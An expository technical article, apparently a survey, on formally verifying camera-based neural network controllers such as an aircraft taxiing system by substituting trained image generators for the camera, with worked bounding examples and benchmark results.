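# Verifying Camera-Based Controllers with Generated Images

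## Why can a camera-based controller not be checked over all possible images?

A camera-based controller uses a neural network to turn each camera image into a command for a machine, such as a steering angle. The machine then moves, so the next image shows the scene from a slightly different place. Engineers train the network by adjusting its many numerical weights until its outputs fit a large set of examples. They never write down the rule that turns pixels into commands, so they can't check it by reading it.

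Formal verification means trying to prove that a system stays safe in every case within a stated range, whereas testing covers only the cases that someone tried. Verification tools have made good progress on controllers that receive a few numbers, such as speed and distance. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that none of these tools applies directly to camera images. Much of the difficulty is that no interpretable equation describes how a physical state produces a camera image.

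### The loop and the safety question

The *state* is the small set of physical quantities that the dynamics track. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, two are enough: its distance from the centreline and its heading error, the angle between its nose and the line. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the control loop as

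x′ = D(x, C(P(x, e)))

The camera P produces an image from the state x and the environment e, which includes the light, the weather, the paint on the ground and anything else in view. The controller C turns the image into a command. The dynamics D determine the new state x′ from the old state and the command, and the loop repeats with a new e.

The *reachable set* contains every state the system can enter from a set of allowed starting states, given any possible environment at each step. The system is safe for a given number of steps if the set of states reachable within those steps contains no unsafe state, such as one with the aircraft off the taxiway. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also requires every trajectory to reach a goal. Without this requirement, a controller that never moved the aircraft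 could pass the safety check.

A single bad command need not lead to an unsafe state, because the controller may correct it after the next image, but a run of small errors, each harmless alone, may well lead to an unsafe state. Proofs about the network's output on single images therefore do not establish whether the system is safe.

### Too many images

If the controller received the state directly, a standard method could check it. The method divides the state space into small rectangles, or *cells*. For each cell, it computes which commands the controller can give and where the system can go under those commands, then marks every cell the system may reach. It repeats this from the marked cells. For the taxiing aircraft, which has two state variables, dividing each variable into 128 intervals gives 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, a manageable number.

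The taxiing controller reads a greyscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) made these images from colour frames of 200 by 360 pixels by cropping out the sky and the aircraft's nose, then averaging the brightest pixels in each of 128 blocks. Each of the 128 pixels is a separate input, so even splitting each pixel's range into just two bins, dark and bright, gives a grid of 2¹²⁸ cells, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Checking them all at a billion cells a second would take about 10²² years.

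Verification tools have better methods than a grid over pixels, and some can handle very large images as long as each pixel varies only a little. But even if a computer could check every possible pixel array, the proof would fail for any useful controller. The arrays include static and checkerboards, but also every correct picture of the runway from every position, and a useful controller steers left for some of these pictures and right for others. If the aircraft is left of the centreline and the camera is allowed to produce any array, the proof has to cover a picture taken from the right of the centreline, which would make the controller steer further left. The proof should instead cover exactly the images that the camera can produce from the aircraft's current state.

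### No formula for the right images

A camera-based controller cannot be checked over all possible images because nobody knows how to define that set mathematically. Cai and colleagues give the example of a requirement on "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". Such images depend on the distance, but also on the car's appearance, the weather and the other objects on the road, which have no complete mathematical description. Cai and colleagues add that geometric camera models can represent perception accurately but do not extend to complex scenes. Geometry can be used to calculate where a painted line falls in the picture, but it is much less useful for predicting how wet concrete looks at four in the afternoon.

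Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that every matrix of pixel values is technically an image, but few of these matrices make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. Specifying safety is also circular, because stating that a car avoids all pedestrians in an image requires knowing from the image whether it contains pedestrians and where they are. A procedure that could determine this flawlessly would already do the job of the perception system being verified.

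Unlike camera-based controllers, the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which are often used to test verifiers, have five inputs that describe the positions and motions of two aircraft. Each input has a meaning and a range, so engineers can write a requirement as a set of inequalities and prove that the networks meet it. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) attribute the very high reliability of some conventional systems to their specifications. They think such reliability is unlikely for learned components, which have no specifications.

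### Why small pixel changes do not fill the gap

Much of the verification literature avoids the problem by starting from images that have already been taken. Julian and colleagues define a network as *locally robust* around an image if its output changes by less than ε whenever no pixel changes by more than δ. This property is precise enough for tools to prove. In the image-classification benchmarks described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, δ typically ranges from 1/255 to 8/255, or one to eight grey levels out of 256.

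Such a set leaves out most of what changes on a real taxiway. A shadow that darkens a patch of concrete from grey level 150 to 100 changes those pixels by 50 levels. Raising δ to 50 would include the shadow, but it would also let every pixel change by up to 50 levels independently of its neighbours, which is enough to erase a faint line or draw a false one. The set would then contain a vast number of images that no camera would take. Bounds of this type also cannot directly model a change of viewpoint, because that moves edges across the image, as *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) notes.

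Lighting and markings also made one real design fail. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, in a flight simulator. Over more than 4,000 runs, they varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of the runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. The causes included dim morning light, the runway markings vanishing where another runway crossed, and the aircraft's own shadow, which moved through the picture on clear afternoons. When the team switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon performance disappeared. Tyre marks had a negligible effect, though one might have expected them to matter. It seems hard to guess in advance which changes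 belong in a specification.

A second weakness of local robustness is that it does not show how much disturbance the whole loop tolerates. To test this, Julian and colleagues searched for sequences of worst-case pixel noise that would push the simulated aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline. They found no such sequence with changes of up to 0.027 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, though this does not prove that none exists. At 0.028, about seven grey levels, they found one that took 26 steps.

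### Bounding a network by hand

Any proof about a controller must bound a network's output over a whole range of inputs. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A network receives the distance x of an approaching aircraft, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y. Each passes its sum through a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output, a steering angle, is the first neuron's value minus the second's. The task is to prove that this angle never exceeds 20.

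Interval arithmetic computes the lowest and highest possible values one operation at a time. The first neuron lies between 2·4 + 3·1 = 11 and 2·6 + 3·5 = 27, and the second between 5 and 11. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs don't change them. The output then lies between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22, and the proof fails because the upper bound is above 20.

But the output can never be 22, because the first neuron gives 27 only when x = 6 and y = 5, and the second gives 5 only when x = 4 and y = 1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two neurons as independent, even though they share their inputs. The true range is 6 to 16. A computed set such as [0, 22], which contains the true set and may be larger, is an *over-approximation*. If it stays within the limit, so does the true set, and the proof is valid. If it crosses the limit, the true set may or may not cross it.

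Splitting the input helps. Cut the range of y at 3 and repeat the arithmetic on each half:

| Range of y | First neuron | Second neuron | Output bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 11 to 27 | 5 to 11 | 0 to 22 |
| 1 to 3 | 11 to 21 | 5 to 9 | 2 to 16 |
| 3 to 5 | 17 to 27 | 7 to 11 | 6 to 20 |

The two halves together give 2 to 20, and the property holds. In this network, the bounds extend past the true range at each end by the width of the x-range plus the width of the y-range, which is 2 + 4 = 6 before the cut and 2 + 2 = 4 after it. Smaller pieces reduce the error, and Wang and colleagues prove that repeated splitting can make it arbitrarily small for any network with finitely many layers. But the size obstacle returns, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every range once gives four pieces for two inputs and 2¹²⁸ for 128 pixels.

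Wang and colleagues also avoid some of the splitting by carrying formulas forward instead of numbers. Here (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which gives the range 6 to 16 directly. This works because neither sum can be negative. If a neuron's sum could lie anywhere between −2 and 4, the ReLU would bend inside that range and no single linear formula would hold. A tool can then enclose the bend between straight lines, which loosens the bounds somewhat, or treat the positive and negative cases separately.

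*Branch and bound* combines these techniques. The tool computes bounds, splits an input range or a neuron wherever the bounds are inconclusive, and repeats until it has proved the property for every piece or found a real violation. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2026 competition ran this scheme on graphics processors, and that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

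A proof for a control loop applies such bounds at every step, first to the possible commands from a cell of states and then to the next states those commands could produce. Akinwande and colleagues label a starting cell *verified* if the bounds prove it safe, *falsified* if a simulated run from it ends in an unsafe state, and *unresolved* otherwise.

### Putting a generator in place of the camera

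Verification works best when a network has few inputs with known ranges, and a camera image meets neither condition. One remedy is to replace the camera in the proof with a *generator*, a network that maps the state and a few *latent variables* to an image. The latent variables are meant to account for differences between images taken in the same state. As Cai and colleagues explain, the proof then covers all images that this generator can produce for a car 5 metres ahead, rather than all images of a car at that distance. The generator's set of images is exactly defined, but it may not include everything a real camera would capture. The generator also reduces the number of inputs. A version of the taxiing network that Ladner and colleagues list as a benchmark has four inputs, two for the state and two latent variables that each range from −0.8 to 0.8. Such a range of latent values is called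 a *latent box*.

Generators come from generative modelling, the branch of machine learning that trains networks to produce data resembling a given collection. A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, consists of two networks trained together. The generator G turns random latent values z into an image, and the discriminator D outputs the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))) over real images x and random z, and adjusts the generator to lower it. In a *conditional* GAN, both networks also receive a label, here the state, so the discriminator can learn to reject a realistic image paired with the wrong state.

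A *variational autoencoder* has no discriminator. An encoder maps each training image to a small region of latent space, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a point in that region; after training, the decoder serves as the generator. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use the conditional form, which maximises

E[log p(x | z, y)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | y))

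where y is the condition. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image x. The second penalises the distance between the encoder's distribution q and a reference distribution p, so that latent points drawn from p also decode to plausible images. Wong and Kolter's purpose was to replace the pixel ball of local robustness with the images a decoder produces over a small ball of latent values, for changes such as lighting that resist any formula.

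A *diffusion model* generates images by removing noise. During training, a network learns to estimate random noise added to real images in varying amounts. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing a little noise each time. In the basic form, the starting noise has as many entries as the image, so the latent space is no smaller than pixel space. A verifier would also have to bound the whole chain of network runs.

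The hope that two or four latent variables could be enough rests on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that the images a camera can actually produce form a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all pixel arrays. This set of images is called the *image manifold*. According to *3L-D* (2026), a study of photographs taken from daylight to near darkness, the manifold's dimension reflects the number of independent factors that vary in the data. If only an aircraft's two state variables and the height of the sun changed, the images would form a three-dimensional set inside the 128-dimensional space of 8 by 16 images. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns that "manifold" is used loosely here, not in its strict mathematical sense.

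Measurements support the hypothesis only roughly. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tests eight methods of estimating dimension on 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each 64 by 64 pixels. The pictures are believed to vary in three ways, two for the camera position and one for the light. The estimates range from 3.49 to 25.71. All are far below the 4,096 pixels in each picture, but the largest is about seven times the smallest, even though the correct answer is supposedly known. The methods are therefore a poor guide to how many latent variables are needed for images of a runway.

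The set may also consist of several disconnected pieces. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence that many common image collections lie on several disconnected manifolds, one for each class of object, while *3L-D* found no sign of this in its own photographs. This matters for a generator because a continuous network maps a connected latent box to a connected set of images. If the real images taken in some state fall into separate groups, say with and without a second runway crossing the first, the generator must either miss a group or produce images between the groups that no camera would take.

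## What can be proved about a single prediction over a latent space?

The simplest proofs with a generator leave out the control loop. Connecting the generator's output to the input of a classifier or steering network gives one larger network that maps latent values to a prediction. A proof then shows that the prediction is right for every latent value in a chosen set. This setting makes it easier to see what a generator contributes to a proof and which gaps it leaves, because nothing moves and no errors build up.

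### From a test set to a generator

Local robustness covers only the neighbourhoods of images that somebody happened to collect. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed to cover a whole class of images instead. They trained a separate GAN for each handwritten digit and called a classifier C globally robust if, for every digit c,

P[ C(G_c(z′)) = c for all z′ within ε of z ] ≥ 1 − δ

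where G_c is the generator for digit c and z is a random latent point. In words, for at least a share 1 − δ of latent points, the classifier must be right on every image generated from the surrounding neighbourhood. The neighbourhood lies in latent space, so a small step can slant a digit or thicken its strokes, which changes many pixels together.

One can estimate this probability by drawing random latent points and attempting a local proof at each. About 10,000 points give a precision of one percentage point. But each proof took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes on a medium-sized network, and at one minute each, 10,000 proofs take about a week. Fijalkow and Gupta considered this infeasible for comparing classifiers, so they used sampling to measure a weaker property, the share of generated images that a classifier labels correctly.

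Even this revealed weaknesses that the test set did not. All eight classifiers scored above 99% on the usual test images, but between 92.8% and 97.7% on images from GANs trained with rotated, sheared and shifted digits.

Some of those errors may come from the generator, since the "correct" label is the digit that the generator was trained to draw. When five people looked at 100 generated digits, four of the images were rubbish or were misread. Fijalkow and Gupta also trained two GANs on separate halves of a larger digit collection and got roughly the same scores from both, which is mild evidence that the choice of generator matters little. However, the two GANs shared a training procedure and their training images came from the same collection, so they would probably miss the same things.

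### Following a segment through the network

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) prove properties over an infinite set of latent values by restricting the set to a line segment. They encode two photographs as latent points e₁ and e₂ and take all the points e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁) for α from 0 to 1. The decoder turns this segment into a continuous series of images. If the photographs are a face and its mirror image, the series tends to show a head turning from one side to the other. They aim to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every image in the series.

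Most verification tools do badly here because they enclose the decoder's images in a convex set, which contains every mixture of any two of its members. An equal mixture of a face turned left and the same face turned right looks like a double exposure. The decoder never produces such an image, but the proof has to cover it, and the classifier could assign it any label.

Mirman and colleagues' tool, ApproxLine, follows the segment itself through the network. A layer of weighted sums maps a straight segment to another straight segment, so the tool only has to compute the new endpoints. A ReLU bends the segment wherever a neuron's sum crosses zero, so the tool cuts it at those points into straight pieces.

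A generator with two pixels is enough to show this. Suppose the sums for its left and right pixels are 4α − 1 and 3 − 4α. Before the ReLU, the possible values form one segment from (−1, 3) to (3, −1). The left sum crosses zero at α = 1/4 and the right sum at α = 3/4, which gives three pieces:

| Range of α | Share of the segment | Pixels before the ReLU | Pixels after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
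| 0 to 1/4 | 25% | (−1, 3) to (0, 2) | (0, 3) to (0, 2) |
| 1/4 to 3/4 | 50% | (0, 2) to (2, 0) | (0, 2) to (2, 0) |
| 3/4 to 1 | 25% | (2, 0) to (3, −1) | (2, 0) to (3, 0) |

Suppose a classifier reports a painted line whenever the two pixels add up to more than 1. Along the chain, the total falls from 3 to 2, stays at 2, then rises to 3. This proves that the classifier reports a line for every α. Interval arithmetic would bound each pixel separately between 0 and 3, and therefore the total between 0 and 6, so it could not prove that the total always exceeds 1.

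Storing the pieces can take too much memory, because each layer can cut them again and their number can grow exponentially with the number of layers. According to Mirman and colleagues, better generators also tend to produce more pieces. To save memory, ApproxLine replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with a box, which records only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. It then uses interval arithmetic on the box through the remaining layers.

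Boxes lose accuracy because they can include values that the network cannot produce. If the tool merged the first two pieces in the example into one box, the left pixel would range from 0 to 2 and the right pixel from 0 to 3. The total could then be anything from 0 to 5, and the tool could prove the requirement only for the third piece. Short pieces are the best ones to merge because their boxes add few of these impossible values.

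### Deterministic and probabilistic bounds

A deterministic proof covers every point of the segment. When it fails, ApproxLine can still bound the share of the segment that meets the requirement. Each piece carries a weight equal to its share of the original segment, and a box carries the sum of the weights it replaced. If α is uniformly random, the probability of meeting the requirement lies between

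- lower bound: e + the weights of the boxes in which every point meets the requirement
- upper bound: e + the weights of the boxes in which at least one point meets it

where e is the share that the tool can confirm on the remaining straight pieces. In the example with the merged box, e is 1/4, the lower bound is 1/4 and the upper bound is 1. The true value is 1.

These bounds are certain, whereas random sampling would give an estimate that is correct with, for example, 99.99% confidence. But the bounds describe points chosen uniformly at random on a latent segment, and nobody knows how often a camera would take the corresponding images. A probability of 0.99 therefore does not mean one failure per hundred real images.

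Mirman and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". The images were 64 by 64 pixels. The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector had 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, the upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average, and the calculation took under 30 seconds. Without merging, the tool often ran out of graphics memory. Sampling often hit the 60-second limit, and a fast convex method proved nothing.

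ApproxLine proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same along the entire segment between one face and its mirror image, with each of four generators. Along a latent segment that adds a moustache, it proved that 30 stayed the same. The attribute "no beard" held on between 83.522% and 83.528% of that segment.

That last result is extremely precise, but it does not show what went wrong on the other 16.5%. The detector may have mistaken a moustache for a beard, or the decoder may have drawn a beard. Mirman and colleagues explain that someone who trusts either the generator or the detector can treat the result as a test of the other. Someone who trusts neither learns only how consistent the two are. A generator that stands in for a camera is also a learned network, so without separate evidence about the generator, the proof can establish only consistency, however tight its bounds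 are.

### Taking the decoder out of the proof

In the CelebA experiment, the decoder contained three quarters of the neurons. Hanspal and Lomuscio removed it from the calculation in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*. They split the classifier into early layers, which turn the image into a list of features, and late layers, which turn the features into a label. They then trained a small invertible network that maps features to latent values. To check a set of latent values, their tool runs this network backwards to get a set of features, then bounds the late layers' outputs over those features. The decoder is used only to help with training and to turn any counterexample into a picture.

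They used three kinds of latent set. The first is Mirman and colleagues' segment. The second varies only latent variables that training has tied to one attribute or one change of pose. The third is a box around an image's latent point, in which all the variables can change at once.

A classifier that predicts gender from CelebA photographs was checked on 100 segments between a face and its mirror image. The FID score in the table measures how much generated images differ from real ones, and lower is better.

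| Method | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a tiny decoder | 61 | 39 | 0 | 218.6 |
| Through a deeper decoder | 64 | 29 | 7 | 107.4 |
| Through a ResNet-18 decoder | 0 | 42 | 58 | 89.6 |
| Through the invertible network, 32 latent variables | 99 | 1 | 0 | 114 |

The decoder with the most realistic images yielded no proofs, and the tool ran out of time on more than half of the segments. This is a serious problem for the approach, because a more realistic generator makes a proof more relevant but harder to complete. A poor decoder can even make a proof misleadingly easy. If it fails to draw a variation such as glasses, the proof may suggest that the classifier tolerates glasses when it has never processed an image with them.

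Hanspal and Lomuscio's method got similar results on larger networks. With a ResNet-18 classifier, it proved 94 to 96 of 100 segments for traffic signs and 92 to 94 for rendered 3D objects. Most proofs took a few seconds. By comparison, Hanspal and Lomuscio report that a 2021 version of Mirman and colleagues' work completed 23.8% of its deterministic proofs on a network with 64,000 activations.

The comparison is not exact, however, because the new proofs cover sets of features and leave out the classifier's early layers. Some of those features may correspond to no image, and a real photograph of a half-turned head may have features that lie off the segment. The counterexamples give an idea of this mismatch. When Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded them into images and ran the full classifier, only 34% of the CelebA counterexamples still caused an error, compared with 85% for traffic signs. A short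 search near the counterexamples raised these figures to 100% and 92%, respectively.

Boxes were far harder to verify than segments. With 32 latent variables, the tool could verify only boxes that extended at most 0.01 in each direction, and only for fewer than 10% of the images. A controller has to handle changes in light, paint and background all at once, so verification needs to cover a box rather than a segment.

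### Learned changes in brightness, angle and weather

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, did verify sets in which all the latent variables vary, though only over short distances. They used Wong and Kolter's conditional autoencoders, with the unaltered image x as the condition and a separate autoencoder for each kind of change, such as fog. The set of altered images is

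S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the latent values that the model considers plausible for x.

Image generators often end with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes each pixel's value between 0 and 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels needs 3,072 of them, and a sigmoid is curved throughout, so a tool cannot split it into straight pieces. Wu and colleagues first enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and attempt the proof. If the tool finds a violation, they check whether each pixel in it matches the sigmoid's true output. For each one that does not, they add a bent line that passes through the true value and excludes the false one, then try again. This refines only the sigmoids whose bounds allowed a false value. The gain was moderate for one pair of networks, where the average provable δ rose from 0.139 to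 0.157 for sheared digits and from 0.273 to 0.287 for foggy photographs.

They then counted how many of 100 correctly classified images they could certify. Results for some of the changes were:

| Images and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
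| Photographs, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Changes that move edges across the image were much harder to certify than changes in brightness or blur. This is discouraging for taxiing and driving, where the view shifts constantly. However, the rows are not strictly comparable, because δ is measured in standard deviations of each learned model, not in degrees or grey levels. The sets are also small. Even δ = 0.5 leaves out most of the variation the model has learned, because under a normal distribution more than 60% of the latent values lie more than half a standard deviation from the mean.

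The training method also affected how many images could be certified. In a separate test on digits, Wu and colleagues certified 62.4% of images at δ = 0.1 for a normally trained classifier and 86.6% for one whose training included images from a learned model of the change.

### Conditions on the latent space

A segment is useful only if moving along it changes what the engineer intended. In an ordinary generator, a step that turns a dog's head may also change its breed. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, tackled this with a framework called GCERT, which sets two conditions. *Independence* means that a step in one direction changes only one property of the image. *Continuity* means that the image changes steadily along the way:

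(1/C) · d(z, z′) ≤ D(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C · d(z, z′)

Here d is the distance between two latent points, D is the difference in meaning between their images and C is a constant. The upper limit rules out sudden jumps, and the lower limit prevents two different latent points from producing the same image.

For independence, GCERT computes how each pixel responds to each latent variable at a given point and extracts perpendicular directions from the result. For continuity, it retrains the generator, adding a penalty that keeps the image at an intermediate point close to a weighted mixture of the images at the two ends. Alone, this penalty would favour the double exposures that Mirman and colleagues wanted to avoid. GCERT also keeps the original training objective, which has to counteract this effect.

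Yuan and colleagues argue that a segment in such a space contains every altered image and no others. The claim that it contains every altered image seems too strong. Continuity prevents two latent points from sharing an image, but it doesn't guarantee that every real photograph of a rotated object has a latent point. No one can check the inequality directly, because D has no formula. The team tested it indirectly on digits by measuring the rectangle around each one, and every check of position, angle, size and shear passed. They also state that GCERT cannot certify changes that were absent from the generator's training images.

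GCERT replaces the sigmoid in the generator's last layer with ReLUs, so a tool can follow a segment exactly. On digits, a simple three-layer classifier tolerated rotations of up to 41.1° on average, and a six-layer classifier trained on rotated digits tolerated 90°. Each proof took less than four seconds. For a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person, closing the eyes or adding glasses left the decision unchanged on only 60.3% to 69.7% of the segment.

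Yuan and colleagues also certified a steering network on 500 dashcam images of 256 by 128 pixels. A generator added rain or fog of adjustable strength to each image, and the verifier tried to prove that the steering decision stayed the same. It succeeded for 97.5% of images in light rain and 70.9% in heavy rain, and for 96.2% in light fog and 61.7% in heavy fog. The verifier used over-approximations, so some proofs may have failed because the bounds were loose, not because the steering decision changed.

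This test excludes changes of viewpoint because the correct steering angle changes with the view. Classifiers don't have this problem, since a stop sign is still a stop sign from any angle. The requirement for a controller has to specify which command is correct for which images.

### Steering commands over an autoencoder's latent space

One way to do this is to sort the images by command. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded camera images and steering commands while a car drove itself around a single-lane track in the CARLA driving simulator. They reduced the images to 80 by 64 greyscale pixels and trained a variational autoencoder with eight latent variables. For each range of commands, they took the latent points of the matching images, discarded those more than two standard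 deviations from the mean, and enclosed the rest in a convex shape with flat sides. They enlarged the shape slightly to include nearby cases.

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had to prove that the decoder and controller together give a command in the required range for every latent point in the shape. Two requirements specified only the steering direction, left or right. Three others specified narrower ranges: −0.4 to −0.1, −0.1 to 0.1, and 0.1 to 0.4. The team tested two controllers, NvidiaNet and ResNet18.

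With clean images, both controllers met all five requirements, and each proof took less than a second. Parameshwaran and Wang then trained new autoencoders on data that included brightness changes or motion blur. Across ten combinations of controller, change and strength, they proved 45 of 50 requirements. NvidiaNet failed the 0.1 to 0.4 requirement once brightness varied by 20%. ResNet18 met all five requirements with variations of up to 40%, but at 50% it failed the 0.1 to 0.4 requirement and one of the two direction requirements.

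These results are weaker than they look because it is unclear which command counts as "right". The text describes commands recorded from the simulator's autopilot, but the formula sorts images by the controller's own output. If the formula is correct, any images on which the controller steers the wrong way would be sorted under the wrong command, and the proof could still succeed. The proof would then show only that the controller behaves consistently between the recorded images.

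Even with the autopilot's commands, the proof assumes that every point inside the shape decodes to an image that calls for the same command. Parameshwaran and Wang infer this because each point is a mixture of recorded points. But a mixture of a gentle bend and a sharp bend in latent space need not decode to a medium bend. They also assume that the controller gives nearly the same command for an original image and its reconstruction, and they aim for a difference of about 1%. Engineers can measure this difference only for recorded images.

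### Checking a generator with a discriminator

None of these latent sets specifies where the vehicle is. A conditional generator does, because it takes a physical quantity as one of its inputs. A tool can then check whether the generated images match that quantity. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for this check, called cGAN, which Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak proposed.

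The generator takes a distance and four latent variables and produces an image of a vehicle that far ahead. The discriminator then outputs a score for how real the image looks and an estimate of the distance. Each problem allows the distance and the latent variables to vary within small ranges. The tool must prove that the estimated distance stays within a range that has the same centre as the input distance range but is slightly wider. To use made-up numbers, if the input distance lies between 4.9 and 5.1 metres, the estimate might have to stay between 4.8 and 5.2.

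The problems have only five inputs, but the networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. They produce images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, and some use a vision transformer, which is harder to bound than a chain of ReLU layers. Five of the seven tools in the 2025 ranking entered this benchmark, including the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

A successful proof shows that, for every combination of inputs in the box, the discriminator's distance estimate differs from the distance given to the generator by no more than the permitted amount. This is useful because random testing could miss a small region where the generator does not respond to its distance input. But the proof does not show that the distance is right, because the two networks learned together from the same images, and such training rewards the generator for images whose estimated distance matches the input. If the generator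 drew every vehicle slightly too small, and the discriminator had learned to estimate distance from drawings of that size, the proof would succeed even though a camera 5 metres behind a real vehicle would record a larger one.

The requirement also leaves out the discriminator's realism score, so an image can pass even if the discriminator rates it as fake. A failed proof may reflect a bad distance estimate for a good image. To find out whether the generator's images match a camera's, someone has to compare them with real images taken at measured distances.

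Another benchmark in the competition, LinearizeNN, drops the discriminator and examines a controller's output directly. It uses the four-input taxiing network mentioned earlier, in which a generator feeds the controller. Over each small region of inputs x, the tool must prove that the steering command u satisfies

Ax + b + l ≤ u ≤ Ax + b + h

where A and b define a linear formula and l and h set the permitted error. As Kaulen and colleagues explain, the aim is to approximate the controller with a set of such formulas. Each proof still concerns a single command, but it bounds that command in terms of the aircraft's position and heading, which is the information needed to calculate where the aircraft goes next.

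## How does a generator make a closed-loop proof possible?

To prove a property of a moving aircraft, a tool has to carry its bounds on one steering command through to the next position, the next sensor reading, and the next command, and then repeat the process. The dynamics determine the next position. Computing the sensor reading from the position is harder, but an exact formula can do it for some sensors.

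### Sensors with an exact formula

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) studies a robot that steers by LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in many directions. If a beam keeps its direction and hits a flat wall, the distance is a linear function of the robot's position. For a wall at x = 10 m and a beam angled 60° away from the shortest path to the wall, the reading is (10 − x)/cos 60° = 20 − 2x metres. This formula holds until the robot moves to where the beam hits a different wall.

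Sun and colleagues therefore divide the workspace into regions, which they call imaging-adapted sets. Within each region, one linear formula gives the LiDAR image from the robot's position. A solver can then check whether a given combination of active and inactive ReLUs is jointly consistent with the network's weights, the robot's dynamics and the LiDAR formula.

Such a proof applies to the sensor itself, as long as the walls are where the map places them and the readings are accurate. But it needs a formula for the sensor's readings, and nobody has one for a camera on a real runway.

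### A network with four inputs instead of 128

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the missing formula with a trained generator. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) later published a journal version under the same title. Their example is the taxiing aircraft. Its state is s = (p, θ), where p is the distance from the centreline in metres and θ is the heading error in degrees. The generator g takes this state and two latent variables, z = (z₁, z₂), and outputs the 128 pixels of an 8 by 16 image. The controller C takes 128 pixels and outputs a steering angle φ. Joined together, they give

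φ = C(g(s, z))

The combined network has four inputs: p, θ, z₁ and z₂. The 128 pixels are intermediate values inside the network, so they can't vary independently. A verifier needs ranges only for the four inputs, and each has one. The proof also no longer has to cover pictures taken from the wrong side of the centreline, provided the generator has learned to produce images that match its state input.

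With f standing for the dynamics over one second, the surrogate system is

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, C(g(s_t, z_t)))

The safety property, P1, is that the aircraft never leaves the runway, which extends 10 m on either side of the centreline. The method proves that |p_t| ≤ 10 at every step t, without a time limit, for every starting state in a certain region and every sequence z₀, z₁, z₂, … with both latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8.

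The latent values may change arbitrarily from one second to the next, so the proof covers a runway whose appearance jumps between extremes every second as well as one that looks much the same throughout. This makes the requirement harder to prove than it would be for steady conditions. The proof does not cover images outside the latent box, and the team had narrowed the latent range before running the proof. It also does not assign probabilities to the images inside the box.

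### Building the generator

The training data were 10,000 images from X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, each paired with the aircraft's position and heading. The "true" images in this study are therefore simulated too. The camera sits on the right wing, and the controller receives one image per second.

The controller comes from the study in which Julian and colleagues searched for damaging pixel noise. They made it as small as they could, with only 32 ReLUs, partly so that a verifier could process it quickly. When they shrink an image, they also shift every pixel by the same amount so that the average brightness is 0.5. They did this to help the controller cope with different lighting, but it should also help a generator. The shift mostly removes any general brightening of the scene before the image reaches the controller, so the latent variables don't have to reproduce it.

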